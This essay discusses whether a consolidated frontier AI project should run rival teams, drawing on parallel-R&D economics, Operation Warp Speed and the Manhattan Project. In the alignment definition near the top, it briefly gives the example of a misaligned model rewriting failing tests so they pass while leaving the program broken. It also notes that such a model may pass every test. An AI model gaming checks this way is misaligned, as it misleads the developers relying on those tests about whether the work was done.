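# Rival teams inside a single frontier AI project

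## What is a single frontier AI project, and why would it contain rival teams?

A consolidated project is one organisation, under one final authority, that does all or nearly all frontier AI development in a country or an alliance. It could be a government programme, a merged company or an international body. No such project exists as of December 2026, and the leading American developers are still separate, competing companies. Since 2024, several writers and one congressional commission have proposed combining their work, mostly for national security reasons.

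Separate companies produce a variety of approaches without anyone planning it, because they hire different people and back different methods. When one company makes a mistake, the others need not repeat it. Merging the companies into a single project would end that variety unless the project recreated some of it internally. The obvious way to try is to set up rival teams, which pursue the same goal separately and whose work someone then compares.

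### Frontier models, alignment and correlated failure

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Models lose this status as more capable ones appear. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model for most of 2023, but a new model with the same abilities would not be one today.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. If a programmer asks a model to repair a program that fails its tests, an aligned model repairs the program, while a misaligned one might rewrite the tests so that they pass and leave the program broken. Nobody knows how hard alignment will be for systems much more capable than people. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls it an open research problem that may not be solved before such systems arrive, and cites Anthropic's view that the difficulty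 could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible". Given that uncertainty, relying on a single method looks rash.

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose two models screen software for security flaws, and each misses one flaw in ten. If their misses are independent, one flaw in a hundred gets past both. But if both models learned from the same examples, and those examples leave out one type of flaw, both will tend to miss that type. In the worst case they miss exactly the same flaws, so the second model adds nothing and one flaw in ten still gets through.

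The faulty collection in that example is a common cause, meaning a shared input, assumption or supplier whose fault makes several teams fail at once. Common causes can be far removed from the research itself. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris describe the baseboard management controller, a small chip on a server's main board that monitors temperature and power and keeps running when the server is off. One Taiwanese firm makes 70% of the world's supply. Two teams that disagree about everything in AI research could still run their models on servers with the same controller, and an attacker who could get into that chip could get into both teams' servers.

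### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a single project in "IV. The Project", a chapter of his book-length manuscript *Situational Awareness*, released in June 2024. His case is mainly a forecast that the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across all cognitive work) by 2027 or 2028, and that the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into it.

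Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the big cloud companies, rather than soldiers taking over the offices. The Pentagon would deal with it much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would work at a secure site. He argued that startups cannot keep their models from foreign spies, that an elected government and not a chief executive should command such a technology, and that competing firms would find it hard to slow down together when safety required it. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast rests on assumptions about the pace of AI that need more scrutiny. The merger has not happened, but the period in which Aschenbrenner predicted it has not ended.

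In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made 32 recommendations. The top one, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The comparison makes the urgency and the source of funding clear, but not the structure, which could be one secret laboratory or federal contracts spread over several companies.

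Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They described three ways a government could work with the laboratories: nationalise them, hire them as contractors, or stay at arm's length and steer them with money and infrastructure. An arm's-length arrangement would not produce a consolidated project, because each company would keep final authority over its own work. Harris and Harris did not pick a detailed design, but they thought a public-private partnership was the realistic form and the Department of Energy its most likely overseer. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including people inside the government, doubted that the government could run the work from day to day. Harris and Harris therefore wanted to limit the government's role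 to high-level supervision and close oversight of security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command.

The amount of money involved supports the same conclusion. They cite an expected $300 billion of infrastructure spending in 2025 by the largest cloud companies, most of it for AI, which is almost a fifth of annual federal discretionary spending. They propose that private investors keep paying for more capable models and take a share of the returns, while the government pays for the security, control and oversight that investors have little reason to fund.

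The government might be able to create a single project without buying or seizing any AI companies. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether centralising is wise, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and direct the supply of essential materials and services. A president could use it to claim so much computing power for one project that nobody outside it could train a frontier model. She adds that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

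The most detailed international version is the philosopher William MacAskill's *An international project to develop AGI*, published by Forethought. It is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic used in training) without the project's approval. Votes would be based on investment, and the United States would hold 52%, enough to decide ordinary business alone. Major decisions, such as which laboratory gets the development contract and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members.

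MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly, because a developer with no competitor close behind can pause for a few months when it needs to. He also wants no single country to end up in control. He published the note as unfinished work and says he has since grown more hesitant about it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

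These arguments for consolidation are about who guards the work, commands it and can stop it. None of them requires everyone inside to use the same method, and a guarded site can hold several research groups as easily as one. But intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that a project could not safely spread its main computing cluster over campuses in different states, because the links between them would be too exposed. If that's right, rival teams would probably share a site, a power supply and a stock of chips, which could affect all of them whatever methods they chose.

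### US policy in December 2026

No federal body is merging the laboratories. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced at the start of October, has the name that most suggests such a merger. The name follows an executive order of 29 September that told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the Force has no budget and no statutory authority. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. One of the four officials, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is investigating two of the AI companies.

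The government's main agreement with the developers also treats them as companies that expect to stay separate. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. On 3 December officials met six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, to set dates for carrying it out. According to the White House, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the end of January 2027.

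In November, the Department of Justice created a Super Intelligence Task Force. Under its founding memorandum, which lawyers summarise in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force coordinates investigations and lawsuits and liaises with Clayton's group. Attorney General Todd Blanche said at the launch that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators" (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission puts federal money into AI, but it funds scientific projects and leaves the laboratories as they are.

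A consolidated project is a possibility to prepare for. MacAskill argues for working out the details now because a sudden event could change political opinion quickly, and a government in a hurry would use whatever design was already available.

### Hedge, check and mixed deployment

People who ask for "rival teams" can mean at least three different things, and the differences matter when deciding how to organise the project.

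One reason to have rival teams is that nobody knows which method will work. As a hedge, the project funds parallel approaches, which are different methods pursued at the same time for a task where one success is enough. The teams don't need to talk to each other, but their approaches need to fail for different reasons, and the project needs a way to recognise a success.

A team acts as a check when it looks for errors in another team's work. It needs access to that work, the skill to find what the other team missed, and a superior who will act on bad news, but it does not need a product of its own. A team that only attacks the builders' model can be an excellent check without being a hedge, because it has no alternative to offer if the builders' method fails.

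Mixed deployment concerns systems already in use. If half of a country's hospitals run one model and half run another that was built differently, a hidden fault in one model leaves the hospitals using the other still working. The project has to finish at least two systems that are good enough to rely on, and then keep them in service.

Suppose a consolidated project wants a model to manage routine work across every federal department. It funds three teams, each with its own alignment method, and sets up an information firewall, a rule that no team may see another's methods or results. After eighteen months the selector, the official who decides which work continues, picks the best of the three models, closes the other two teams and installs copies of the winner in every department.

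This works well as a hedge. If each of the three methods independently has an even chance of working, the probability that at least one works is seven in eight, against one in two for a single team. The selector still has to pick a sound model if one exists. The arrangement provides no check, because no team ever saw another's work. It also fails completely as mixed deployment, because every department now runs the same system and is exposed to any flaw in it.

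The selector could instead lift the firewall before the final choice and have the losing teams try to break the winner's model. This would give the project a check but delay it by two months, and every department would still end up with the same system. If the selector also keeps the runner-up in service in half of the departments, the project gets mixed deployment too, but it must maintain two systems indefinitely, and half of the government works with the second-place system. An official with a budget to defend will be tempted by down-selection, which means cutting a field of competing designs to one or a few. Down-selection is simply the last step of a hedge, but cutting to one system removes the whole benefit of mixed deployment.

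### How little has been written

Almost nobody has studied rival teams inside a consolidated AI project. Aschenbrenner conceded that "scarcely any attention" had gone into how his project would be organised. MacAskill would let the international body hire "one or more companies", which leaves room for two contractors with rival methods, but he does not work out how they would compete. Hastings-Woodhouse does recommend a separate team for each line of safety research. Critics of centralisation, such as Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, focus mostly on whether there should be a single project, and less on how to organise it.

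Much of the evidence therefore has to come from the economics of parallel research, American weapons programmes of the 1940s and 1950s, and tests of how often different AI models make the same mistakes. The weapons programmes are an imperfect guide to AI, because a missile's failure on the test range is obvious, whereas a misaligned model may pass every test its developers think to run. Having three candidates helps much less if the selector can't tell success from failure.

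## When is it better to fund several approaches at once?

Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, worked out the case for parallel research in the 1950s. The usual practice was to compare designs on paper and fund only the best one, since paying two contractors to solve the same problem looked wasteful. The RAND group thought the paper comparisons were too poor to choose by. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) recounts that they objected most to specifying a whole weapon system before anyone had begun to develop it.

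### Why early estimates mislead

*Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962) measured the error in early estimates of production cost for 22 aircraft and missiles by dividing the latest available estimate by the earliest. The ratio averaged 1.3 for cargo planes and tankers, which resembled commercial aircraft, and 17 for missiles. The ratio for one missile was almost 58. Some of this growth came from inflation and from shorter production runs, which raise the cost of each unit. After adjusting for both, the average ratio for all 22 was still between 2.4 and 3.2 across two sets of calculations.

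In one of the adjusted sets, the missile ratios ran from about 1 to almost 15. When errors vary that much, a design that looks cheap on paper can easily turn out to be the expensive one. A standard correction, such as multiplying every first estimate by three, would not fix the ranking because it leaves the designs in the same order. It would be enough only if every estimate were too low by the same factor.

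First estimates are quick and cheap because they need only a design study, but they are unreliable because nobody has built anything yet. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, found that four of six fighter projects ended up with different engines from the ones planned and five needed extensive changes to the airframe. Aerodynamic equations could predict only roughly how a new compressor would perform, so engineers had to build one and run it.

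The RAND argument depends on how much developers can learn from a modest amount of building. A jet engine might cost more than $150 million to develop. Testing a preliminary model cost perhaps $5 million to $15 million and gave a much better forecast than a design study. By the time a developer had spent a third to a half of the full budget, it was usually fairly clear which engines would be good. The developer could therefore start several engines and drop the bad ones before the largest costs. If developers could learn only by finishing an engine, a second project would still protect against the first one failing, but they would have to pay its full development cost.

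Frederic Scherer, then studying weapons buying at Harvard, replied in a comment printed with Klein's paper that developers find out early whether a design is technically feasible, but usually find out late whether it is reliable, what it costs to operate and how useful it is. He also guessed that unforeseeable and unavoidable technical problems explained less than 30% of the overruns his group had studied, and attributed the rest to salesmanship, changes of plan and other human causes. Klein wanted much more evidence before he believed that.

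Scherer's distinction between feasibility, which a project can learn about early, and reliability, which it learns about later, seems right, but it creates a problem for a consolidated AI project. A misaligned model may pass its early tests, so whether an alignment method works is more like a question of reliability than one of feasibility. The project may therefore have to fund its rival teams almost to the end, which would make funding them all much more expensive than it was for Klein's engines.

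### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. He most favored parallel work when the advance sought was large, when it was very uncertain which alternative was best, and when prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through a numerical example that Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of testing as a good design. A good design takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design can still be finished, but that takes $100 million and 50 months. The air force builds one or more prototypes at the same time, then finishes a good design if it has one and a poor one if it doesn't.

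| Prototypes | Chance of a good design | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month adds $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| 5 | 92% | $103.9m | 42.3 months | $146.2m |

The second prototype costs $10 million and raises the chance of a good design by 24 percentage points. A good design saves $50 million, so the expected saving is $12 million. Each later prototype has an expected saving below its cost, so the air force would fund it only to finish sooner. If the air force values each month saved at $1 million, as Nelson supposed, three prototypes are best.

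Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. Scherer calculates that an air force willing to build up to three prototypes in turn, stopping at the first good one, would expect to spend $80.4 million and wait 65.7 months. This costs less and takes longer than any option in the table. Compared with building two prototypes side by side, it costs $7.6 million less but takes about 15 months longer, so parallel work is worth the extra money only if saving a month is worth more than about half a million dollars.

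The case for parallel teams therefore depends heavily on urgency. Lenfle quotes Nelson as saying that if time was not of major importance, more background research should come before any development. Nelson's reason for funding parallel teams is stronger for someone who thinks a rival country is about to build very powerful AI than for someone who thinks the project has years to spare.

A project can also combine parallel and sequential work. In Scherer's simulations, spreading the trials over two rounds was substantially more profitable than running them all at once, because an early success made the second round unnecessary. A third or fourth round added little further profit.

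Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, asked when a manager should start a second approach and how long to keep it going. They listed three possible benefits of parallel approaches: better information for choosing between them, options that stay open, and a hedge against an unsatisfactory outcome. From studies of real projects and a computer simulation, they concluded that managers could collect the cost and benefit figures they needed, and that ignoring those figures was expensive.

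### How many teams

Let p be the chance that any one team succeeds, and suppose the teams succeed or fail independently. One team fails with probability 1 - p, and all n teams fail with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^n.

If each team independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% with two teams, 66% with three, 76% with four and 83% with five. The fifth team costs as much as the first but adds only 7 points, compared with the first team's 30. RAND's researchers found the same diminishing returns in weapons development. According to Lenfle, a 1960 book by Charles Hitch and Roland McKean concluded that the benefit of another trial drops rapidly beyond three or four.

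Three or four approaches is a reasonable number when each has a fair chance, but too few when each is a long shot. If each team has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% with four teams and 64% with 20. Scherer considered searches in which one trial in a hundred succeeds, as in early drug discovery. When a success would bring in 25 times the cost of a trial every year, the most profitable single round had 108 trials, which still gave only a 66% chance of a success. Nobody has a trustworthy estimate of the chance that any given method of aligning very capable AI will work, so the RAND number can't simply be applied to alignment.

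Staff, as well as money, limits how many approaches a project can pursue. In his 1962 comment, Scherer pointed out that every additional approach takes some of the best engineers away from the others, and that in many cases it would be preferable to put most of them on one. He had also seen managers so overwhelmed by alternatives with different advantages that choosing among them caused costly delays. The formula leaves out both effects and holds p fixed no matter how thinly the project spreads its people.

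### Several approaches, or one that learns

A project can also deal with uncertainty by backing one approach and repeatedly changing it. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* (Sommer and Loch, 2004) compares this trial-and-error learning with selectionism, in which a project runs several approaches independently and picks the best at the end.

*Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty* (De Meyer, Loch and Pich, 2006) uses "unforeseeable uncertainty" to mean that people have failed to think of some of the factors that will decide the outcome, rather than that they don't know the odds. Its example is Circored, a plant that used hot, pressurised hydrogen to turn iron ore into briquettes. The builders had listed the risks in detail and planned a response to each. When they started the plant in 1999, few of the listed problems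 occurred, but for more than a year one unlisted problem followed another. For each repair, the team had to spend days cooling the plant and clearing out the explosive gas. The company replaced the project's leaders, and the plant worked in 2001. A second plant built from the same lists might have had the same unlisted problems.

Sommer and Loch simulated a project as a search over a rugged landscape, a surface with many peaks. Each point is a possible design, and its height is the design's payoff. A team improves its design in small steps, so it usually ends up on a nearby peak, which may be low. Several teams starting from different places reach different peaks, and the manager can keep the highest. When the manager knows all the relevant factors, a more complex project justifies more teams because there are more peaks where a team can get stuck.

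Unforeseen factors can make the best number of teams fall, rather than rise, as a project becomes more complex. The manager is then judging the approaches by a flawed model of the project, and greater complexity means each trial reveals less about their true value. If the teams also can't test their work in realistic conditions, learning from one approach works better in the simulation than choosing among several.

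An AI project could easily be in that position. The most realistic test of a model that will run a country's federal departments is to let it run them, and by then the project has already chosen a model. But trial and error is risky too, because it works only if the project can notice its errors and survive them. The result is better read as a reason to fund realistic tests before funding a fifth team.

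### The ceiling set by a shared assumption

The formula above also assumes independence, which rival teams in one organisation are unlikely to have. Suppose all of them rely on one assumption, for example that a certain test detects deception by a model, and let c be the chance that it is false and sinks every team. For the project to succeed, the assumption must hold, which has probability 1 - c, and then at least one team must succeed. The chance of success becomes

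(1 - c)(1 - (1 - p)^n).

If four teams each have an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. It falls to 53% if they all rely on an assumption that has a 30% chance of being false, in which case they all fail. Eight teams raise it to 66% and sixteen to just under 70%, but no number of teams can raise it past 70%. Halving the chance that the assumption is false gives four teams a 65% chance, almost as much as doubling the number of teams. Finding one team that doesn't need the assumption could be worth more than adding several that do.

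Here p is the chance that a team succeeds if the shared assumption is true. If 30% were instead each team's overall chance, including the risk that the assumption is false, the chance that at least one of four teams succeeds would be 63%, and adding more teams still could not raise it above 70%.

Scherer gives a reason to expect a sizeable c inside a single project. His calculations treat trials as independent, but he warns that they may not be when one organisation launches several and favours certain broad technical approaches. He illustrates overlap with a simulated dartboard of 100 prizes, where hitting the same prize twice adds nothing. Even with random throws, about 36 in every 100 were repeats, and an organisation that favoured certain approaches would produce more.

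### Kitcher's argument for backing the weaker method

When scientists can all see that one method is more promising, each of them individually seems to have good reason to use it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990) that the community may still do better if some of them work on the less promising method, because the tenth person to work on one method adds less than the first person to work on another.

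Suppose a project has ten researchers and two possible methods, which succeed or fail independently. If all ten work on the better method, it has a 60% chance of success. If seven work on it and three work on the weaker one, the methods have 55% and 30% chances of success, respectively. The split raises the chance that at least one method works from 60% to 68.5%, although the three work on a method that will probably fail.

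A planner with authority over all ten could assign them this way, so central control is in principle compatible with variety. Kitcher also thought that scientists might get close to a good division without a planner, because ambition would draw some of them to the less crowded method, where fewer people would share the credit. A consolidated project can't count on that if one office controls pay, promotion and computing power and everyone knows which method it prefers, so its planner would have to protect the weaker method on purpose. The planner would also need to know roughly how each method's chances change as people join it, and would have to rely on the kind of early estimates that misled the Air Force.

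### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's Covid-19 vaccine programme, is a recent test of the theory. It began in May 2020, and its planners aimed for two candidates on each of four platforms (general techniques for making a vaccine). The government awarded large contracts for six candidates on three platforms.

| Vaccine | Platform | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
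| Pfizer-BioNTech | Messenger RNA (genetic instructions for making a viral protein) | US emergency authorisation on 11 December 2020, after a trial showed about 95% efficacy |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | US emergency authorisation on 18 December 2020, after a trial showed about 94% efficacy |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Adenovirus vector (a harmless virus that carries the instructions) | US emergency authorisation in February 2021; strict limits in 2022 because of rare blood clots; authorisation ended in 2023 |
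| Oxford-AstraZeneca | Adenovirus vector | Wide use in other countries from the turn of 2021; no US authorisation |
| Novavax | Protein with an immune booster | US emergency authorisation in July 2022 |
| Sanofi-GSK | Protein with an immune booster | Long delay after a weak response in older adults; European approval in late 2022; no US authorisation |

The fourth platform was a weakened virus that can still copy itself. Merck dropped its candidates of that type in January 2021, after early trials showed weak immune responses.

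The conditions for developing Covid-19 vaccines were close to the ones Nelson described. Delay was extremely expensive. Congress had passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion, while funding an extra vaccine cost a few billion dollars at most. Nobody knew which platform would work best. An official who went by track record might have chosen protein vaccines, because doctors had used them against hepatitis B for decades and messenger RNA had never produced a licensed vaccine. The two messenger RNA vaccines reached Americans first, and the protein vaccines came a year and a half later or not at all.

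Using different vaccine platforms also protected against the risk that vaccines of one type would share a fault. The Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines, both based on adenoviruses, caused the same rare and dangerous blood clots. In a portfolio of six adenovirus vaccines, all six might have had that problem.

The six vaccines still shared some possible causes of failure. All six trained the immune system to target the spike protein on the surface of the virus. The spike turned out to be a good target, but if it had been a bad one, all six would have failed. One factory in Baltimore also made ingredients for both adenovirus vaccines, and a mix-up there in early 2021 ruined material for up to 15 million Janssen doses.

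The case supports the theory but doesn't prove that the government's portfolio produced the result. Pfizer accepted an advance order from the programme but no federal money for development, so the first vaccine might have arrived at about the same time anyway. The second vaccine was valuable even though the first one worked, because no single company could quickly make enough doses for the whole country.

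Choosing among the vaccine candidates was also unusually easy. Each company gave its vaccine or a placebo to tens of thousands of volunteers and counted how many in each group fell ill. Candidates that failed were not distributed, so they hurt almost nobody. The formula for the probability of at least one success gives failures no weight, which is reasonable for a hedge when failures do so little harm. It is the wrong formula if a single bad AI system can do the harm by itself, because each additional team is another chance of building one.

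## What did the Manhattan Project gain from its parallel routes to the bomb?

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the United States between 1942 and 1945. Nelson used it as an example in his 1959 paper on parallel research because its leaders paid for several methods at once when they couldn't tell which would work. They had to make enough of a material that could explode and design a bomb that would set it off.

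### Making the material

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits an atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those neutrons split more atoms. In 1942 physicists had two candidate materials.

The Manhattan Project pursued two bomb materials, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only one part in 140 of natural uranium (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 2010). Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which has the same chemistry and is only about 1% heavier, so engineers had to separate the two by weight. Plutonium is made from uranium-238 in a nuclear reactor. Because it is a different element, chemists can extract it from the reactor's fuel. This made plutonium easier to separate, but physicists knew almost nothing about it, whereas they understood uranium-235 fairly well. Pursuing both materials was a good hedge because each was likely to present different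 problems.

By May 1942 there were five ways of making material for a bomb: three processes for separating uranium and two kinds of reactor. James Conant, a chemist who helped to run the government's wartime research, wrote to his superior Vannevar Bush that all five looked equally promising. He expected unforeseen delays to put the slowest method six months or a year behind the fastest. He wrote that anyone who discarded some of the methods at that point might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Lenfle quotes the letter, though he takes all five to be uranium processes.

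General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took over the project that September, asked scientists in Chicago on 5 October how accurately they could estimate the amount of material in a bomb. They thought they were right to within a factor of ten, so an estimate of 100 pounds could mean anything from 10 pounds to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. That month he also made it a rule that, when the choice was between a good method and a promising one, the project would build both, because time mattered more than money.

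The project still dropped some methods or gave them little support. The table shows what happened to each, with costs from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Method | How it works | What the project did | Cost to end of 1945 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centrifuge | Spinning uranium gas pushes the heavier atoms outwards | Dropped it in November 1942 | No separate figure |
| Gaseous diffusion | Lighter uranium passes more readily through a porous barrier | Built the K-25 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | $512 million |
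| Electromagnetic separation | A magnetic field bends the path of lighter atoms more sharply | Built the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge | $478 million |
| Thermal diffusion | Lighter uranium gathers near the heat source in a tall column | Passed it over in 1942, then built the S-50 plant at Oak Ridge in 1944 | $16 million |
| Graphite reactor | Graphite slows the neutrons, and the reactor makes plutonium | Built the Hanford works in Washington state | $390 million |
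| Heavy-water reactor | Heavy water slows the neutrons instead | Built heavy-water plants as a backup but used little of their product | $27 million |

The project cost $1.89 billion, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 prices. About 80% of the money went on plants for making the two bomb materials, and only 4% on Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs (Wellerstein, 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*). Adding another bomb design was therefore far cheaper than adding another way of making material.

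Groves's hedge was also more expensive than the one the RAND economists later recommended, which relied on cheap early versions. In November 1942 the project's leaders decided to skip pilot plants and go straight from laboratory research to full-scale factories. This saved time, but they had to commit most of each method's cost before they knew whether it worked.

The later history of uranium separation supports Conant's warning about early rankings. In 1940, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, scientists considered gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge the two most promising methods. The project dropped the centrifuge two years later. K-25 had so much trouble with its barrier that project leaders reduced it to a supporting role in 1943, yet the United States relied on gaseous diffusion alone throughout the Cold War. Commercial plants now use centrifuges.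 This doesn't prove that dropping the centrifuge was a mistake, since a method that proves better over forty years may still take too long to develop during a war.

### The two bomb designs

A bomb has to hold its material in a form that can't sustain a chain reaction, then change that form very quickly. The gun design does this by firing one piece of material into another. In the implosion design, explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it inwards until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. The squeeze has to be almost perfectly even on all sides, which nobody had ever achieved.

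Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, gave the gun top priority and assigned a small group to implosion as a backup. A third, smaller group studied a fusion bomb, although nobody expected to finish one during the war. Most of the work on the gun focused on a plutonium version, because the laboratory could adapt a working plutonium gun to uranium with minor changes.

This plan assumed that both materials would work in a gun. Only the implosion group was working on a design that did not depend on that, and it got little help for most of 1943. According to the Department of Energy, William "Deke" Parsons, who ran weapons engineering at Los Alamos, gave implosion a low priority, and Seth Neddermeyer did his early tests in relative obscurity. The group's prospects improved late that year, when the mathematician John von Neumann visited and suggested that a much faster squeeze would also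 be more even. The idea excited Oppenheimer, who put the chemist George Kistiakowsky in charge of perfecting it.

### The crisis of 1944

By spring 1944 every uranium delivery was late. The Y-12 electromagnetic plant kept breaking down, the K-25 gaseous diffusion plant still had no suitable barrier, and neither method had enriched uranium enough for a bomb.

The news about plutonium was worse. Los Alamos had based its plans on tiny samples made in a particle accelerator at Berkeley. In April the laboratory received its first samples from a reactor, and their atoms split on their own five times as often. Plutonium that stays in a reactor can absorb an extra neutron and turn into plutonium-240, which splits on its own and gives off stray neutrons. Glenn Seaborg, one of plutonium's discoverers, had warned of this. In a gun, the stray neutrons would start the reaction before the two pieces of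 plutonium had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle.

Researchers repeated the measurements until July and kept getting the same result. On 17 July the leaders gave up on the plutonium gun. The project now had no suitable design for a plutonium bomb, and no usable supply of the enriched uranium that the gun design needed.

On 7 August Groves gave the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, a new timetable. He promised a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of that year. Implosion bombs might be ready in the second quarter of 1945, but only if the experiments went well.

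Part of the solution came from outside the project. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had been developing thermal diffusion, mainly because the Navy wanted nuclear power for submarines. President Roosevelt had told the Army to keep the Navy out of the bomb effort, and Bush and Conant had read Abelson's reports in 1942 and judged his process too slow to contribute much. But Abelson kept his Navy funding, and in January 1944 he began building a plant with 100 columns in Philadelphia. The Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion* says that Oppenheimer wrote to Groves about Abelson's work in late April, although Lenfle dates the suggestion to June. Groves ordered a plant with 2,142 columns and gave the contractor 90 days to get it running.

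Abelson's process could not make bomb-grade uranium, so Oppenheimer proposed using its output as raw material for Y-12, the electromagnetic plant. Y-12 could process only a limited amount of uranium a day, so it produced more uranium-235 when the uranium it received was already richer in it. Raising the share of uranium-235 in that material from 0.7% to 0.84% would increase Y-12's output by about a fifth. In early 1945 S-50 and K-25 each began to supply Y-12. By April the managers had confirmed that the best order was S-50, then K-25, then Y-12.

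Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos around implosion in two weeks, but he was careful about closing the plutonium gun programme. The day after the decision, he wrote to Groves that the measurements were new and their interpretation might be wrong. For the next month, he wanted the laboratory to keep the essential staff and equipment and to be able to restart the work without losing more than a month's progress.

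The implosion bomb worked in a test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The United States dropped the uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and an implosion bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August.

### Competing methods and combined methods

Lenfle thinks the early theorists of parallel research missed the most useful part of this history. Until mid-1944, he argues, the Manhattan Project raced its methods against each other, much as the theory described, and reached a dead end. It recovered when its leaders stopped treating the methods as competitors and combined the uranium plants, added a method they had rejected, and moved staff from the gun design to implosion.

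The formula 1 - (1 - p)^n counts every method as a success or a failure, so it misses the value of combining partial successes. In summer 1944, none of the three uranium plants could supply a bomb alone, so a manager looking for a single winner would have abandoned all of them, even though together they could supply one.

However, Lenfle probably makes the break between the two periods too sharp. According to the Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb*, the leaders had already decided in summer 1943, a year before the crisis, to combine plants by having K-25 feed Y-12. Competition between methods also didn't cause the trouble with plutonium, which would have ruined the plutonium gun under any management. Ranking the methods did slow the recovery, because it left thermal diffusion outside the project and implosion short of staff. But Los Alamos had an implosion group to expand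 only because Oppenheimer had supported a backup from the start.

Methods can be combined only when their results fit together. All three uranium plants took in uranium and raised its share of uranium-235, so any plant could feed another. The gun and implosion designs had no such common product, so Los Alamos had to finish both or choose one. Two alignment methods might combine as the uranium plants did if one cleans a model's training data and the other monitors the finished model. If both change the same model's training, one could undo the other's effect.

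Combining parallel routes also reduces the protection they offer if one fails. At the start, one good uranium process would have been enough, but the Department of Energy concludes that it eventually took all three plants to make enough uranium for one bomb.

### Was the hedge worth the money?

The three uranium plants cost just over $1 billion, more than half the project's budget, and supplied the uranium for one bomb during the war. Hanford cost $390 million and supplied the plutonium for the test device, the Nagasaki bomb and another that went unused. In hindsight, plutonium and implosion alone would have given the United States a working bomb by July 1945.

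But nobody could have known that in August 1944, when implosion looked unlikely to work and the uranium gun was the safer option. If the leaders had backed plutonium alone, success would have depended on Kistiakowsky's explosives. With uranium alone, the United States could have expected one bomb by August 1945 and perhaps two more that year. Paying for both was reasonable for people who badly wanted a bomb before the war ended.

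The project's leaders hurried partly because they thought Germany was closer to a bomb than it was. The project began because its founders feared that Germany would build one first. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a rapid bomb programme in June 1942, a month after Conant's letter. The Allies kept worrying until an intelligence mission in 1944 found how little progress the Germans had made. By then the war with Japan gave American leaders another reason to want a bomb soon. Still, for two years the project's leaders overestimated the value of each month saved, because they knew too little about their rival. A government that consolidates AI development to beat another country could make the same mistake.

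### One director and few rival organisations

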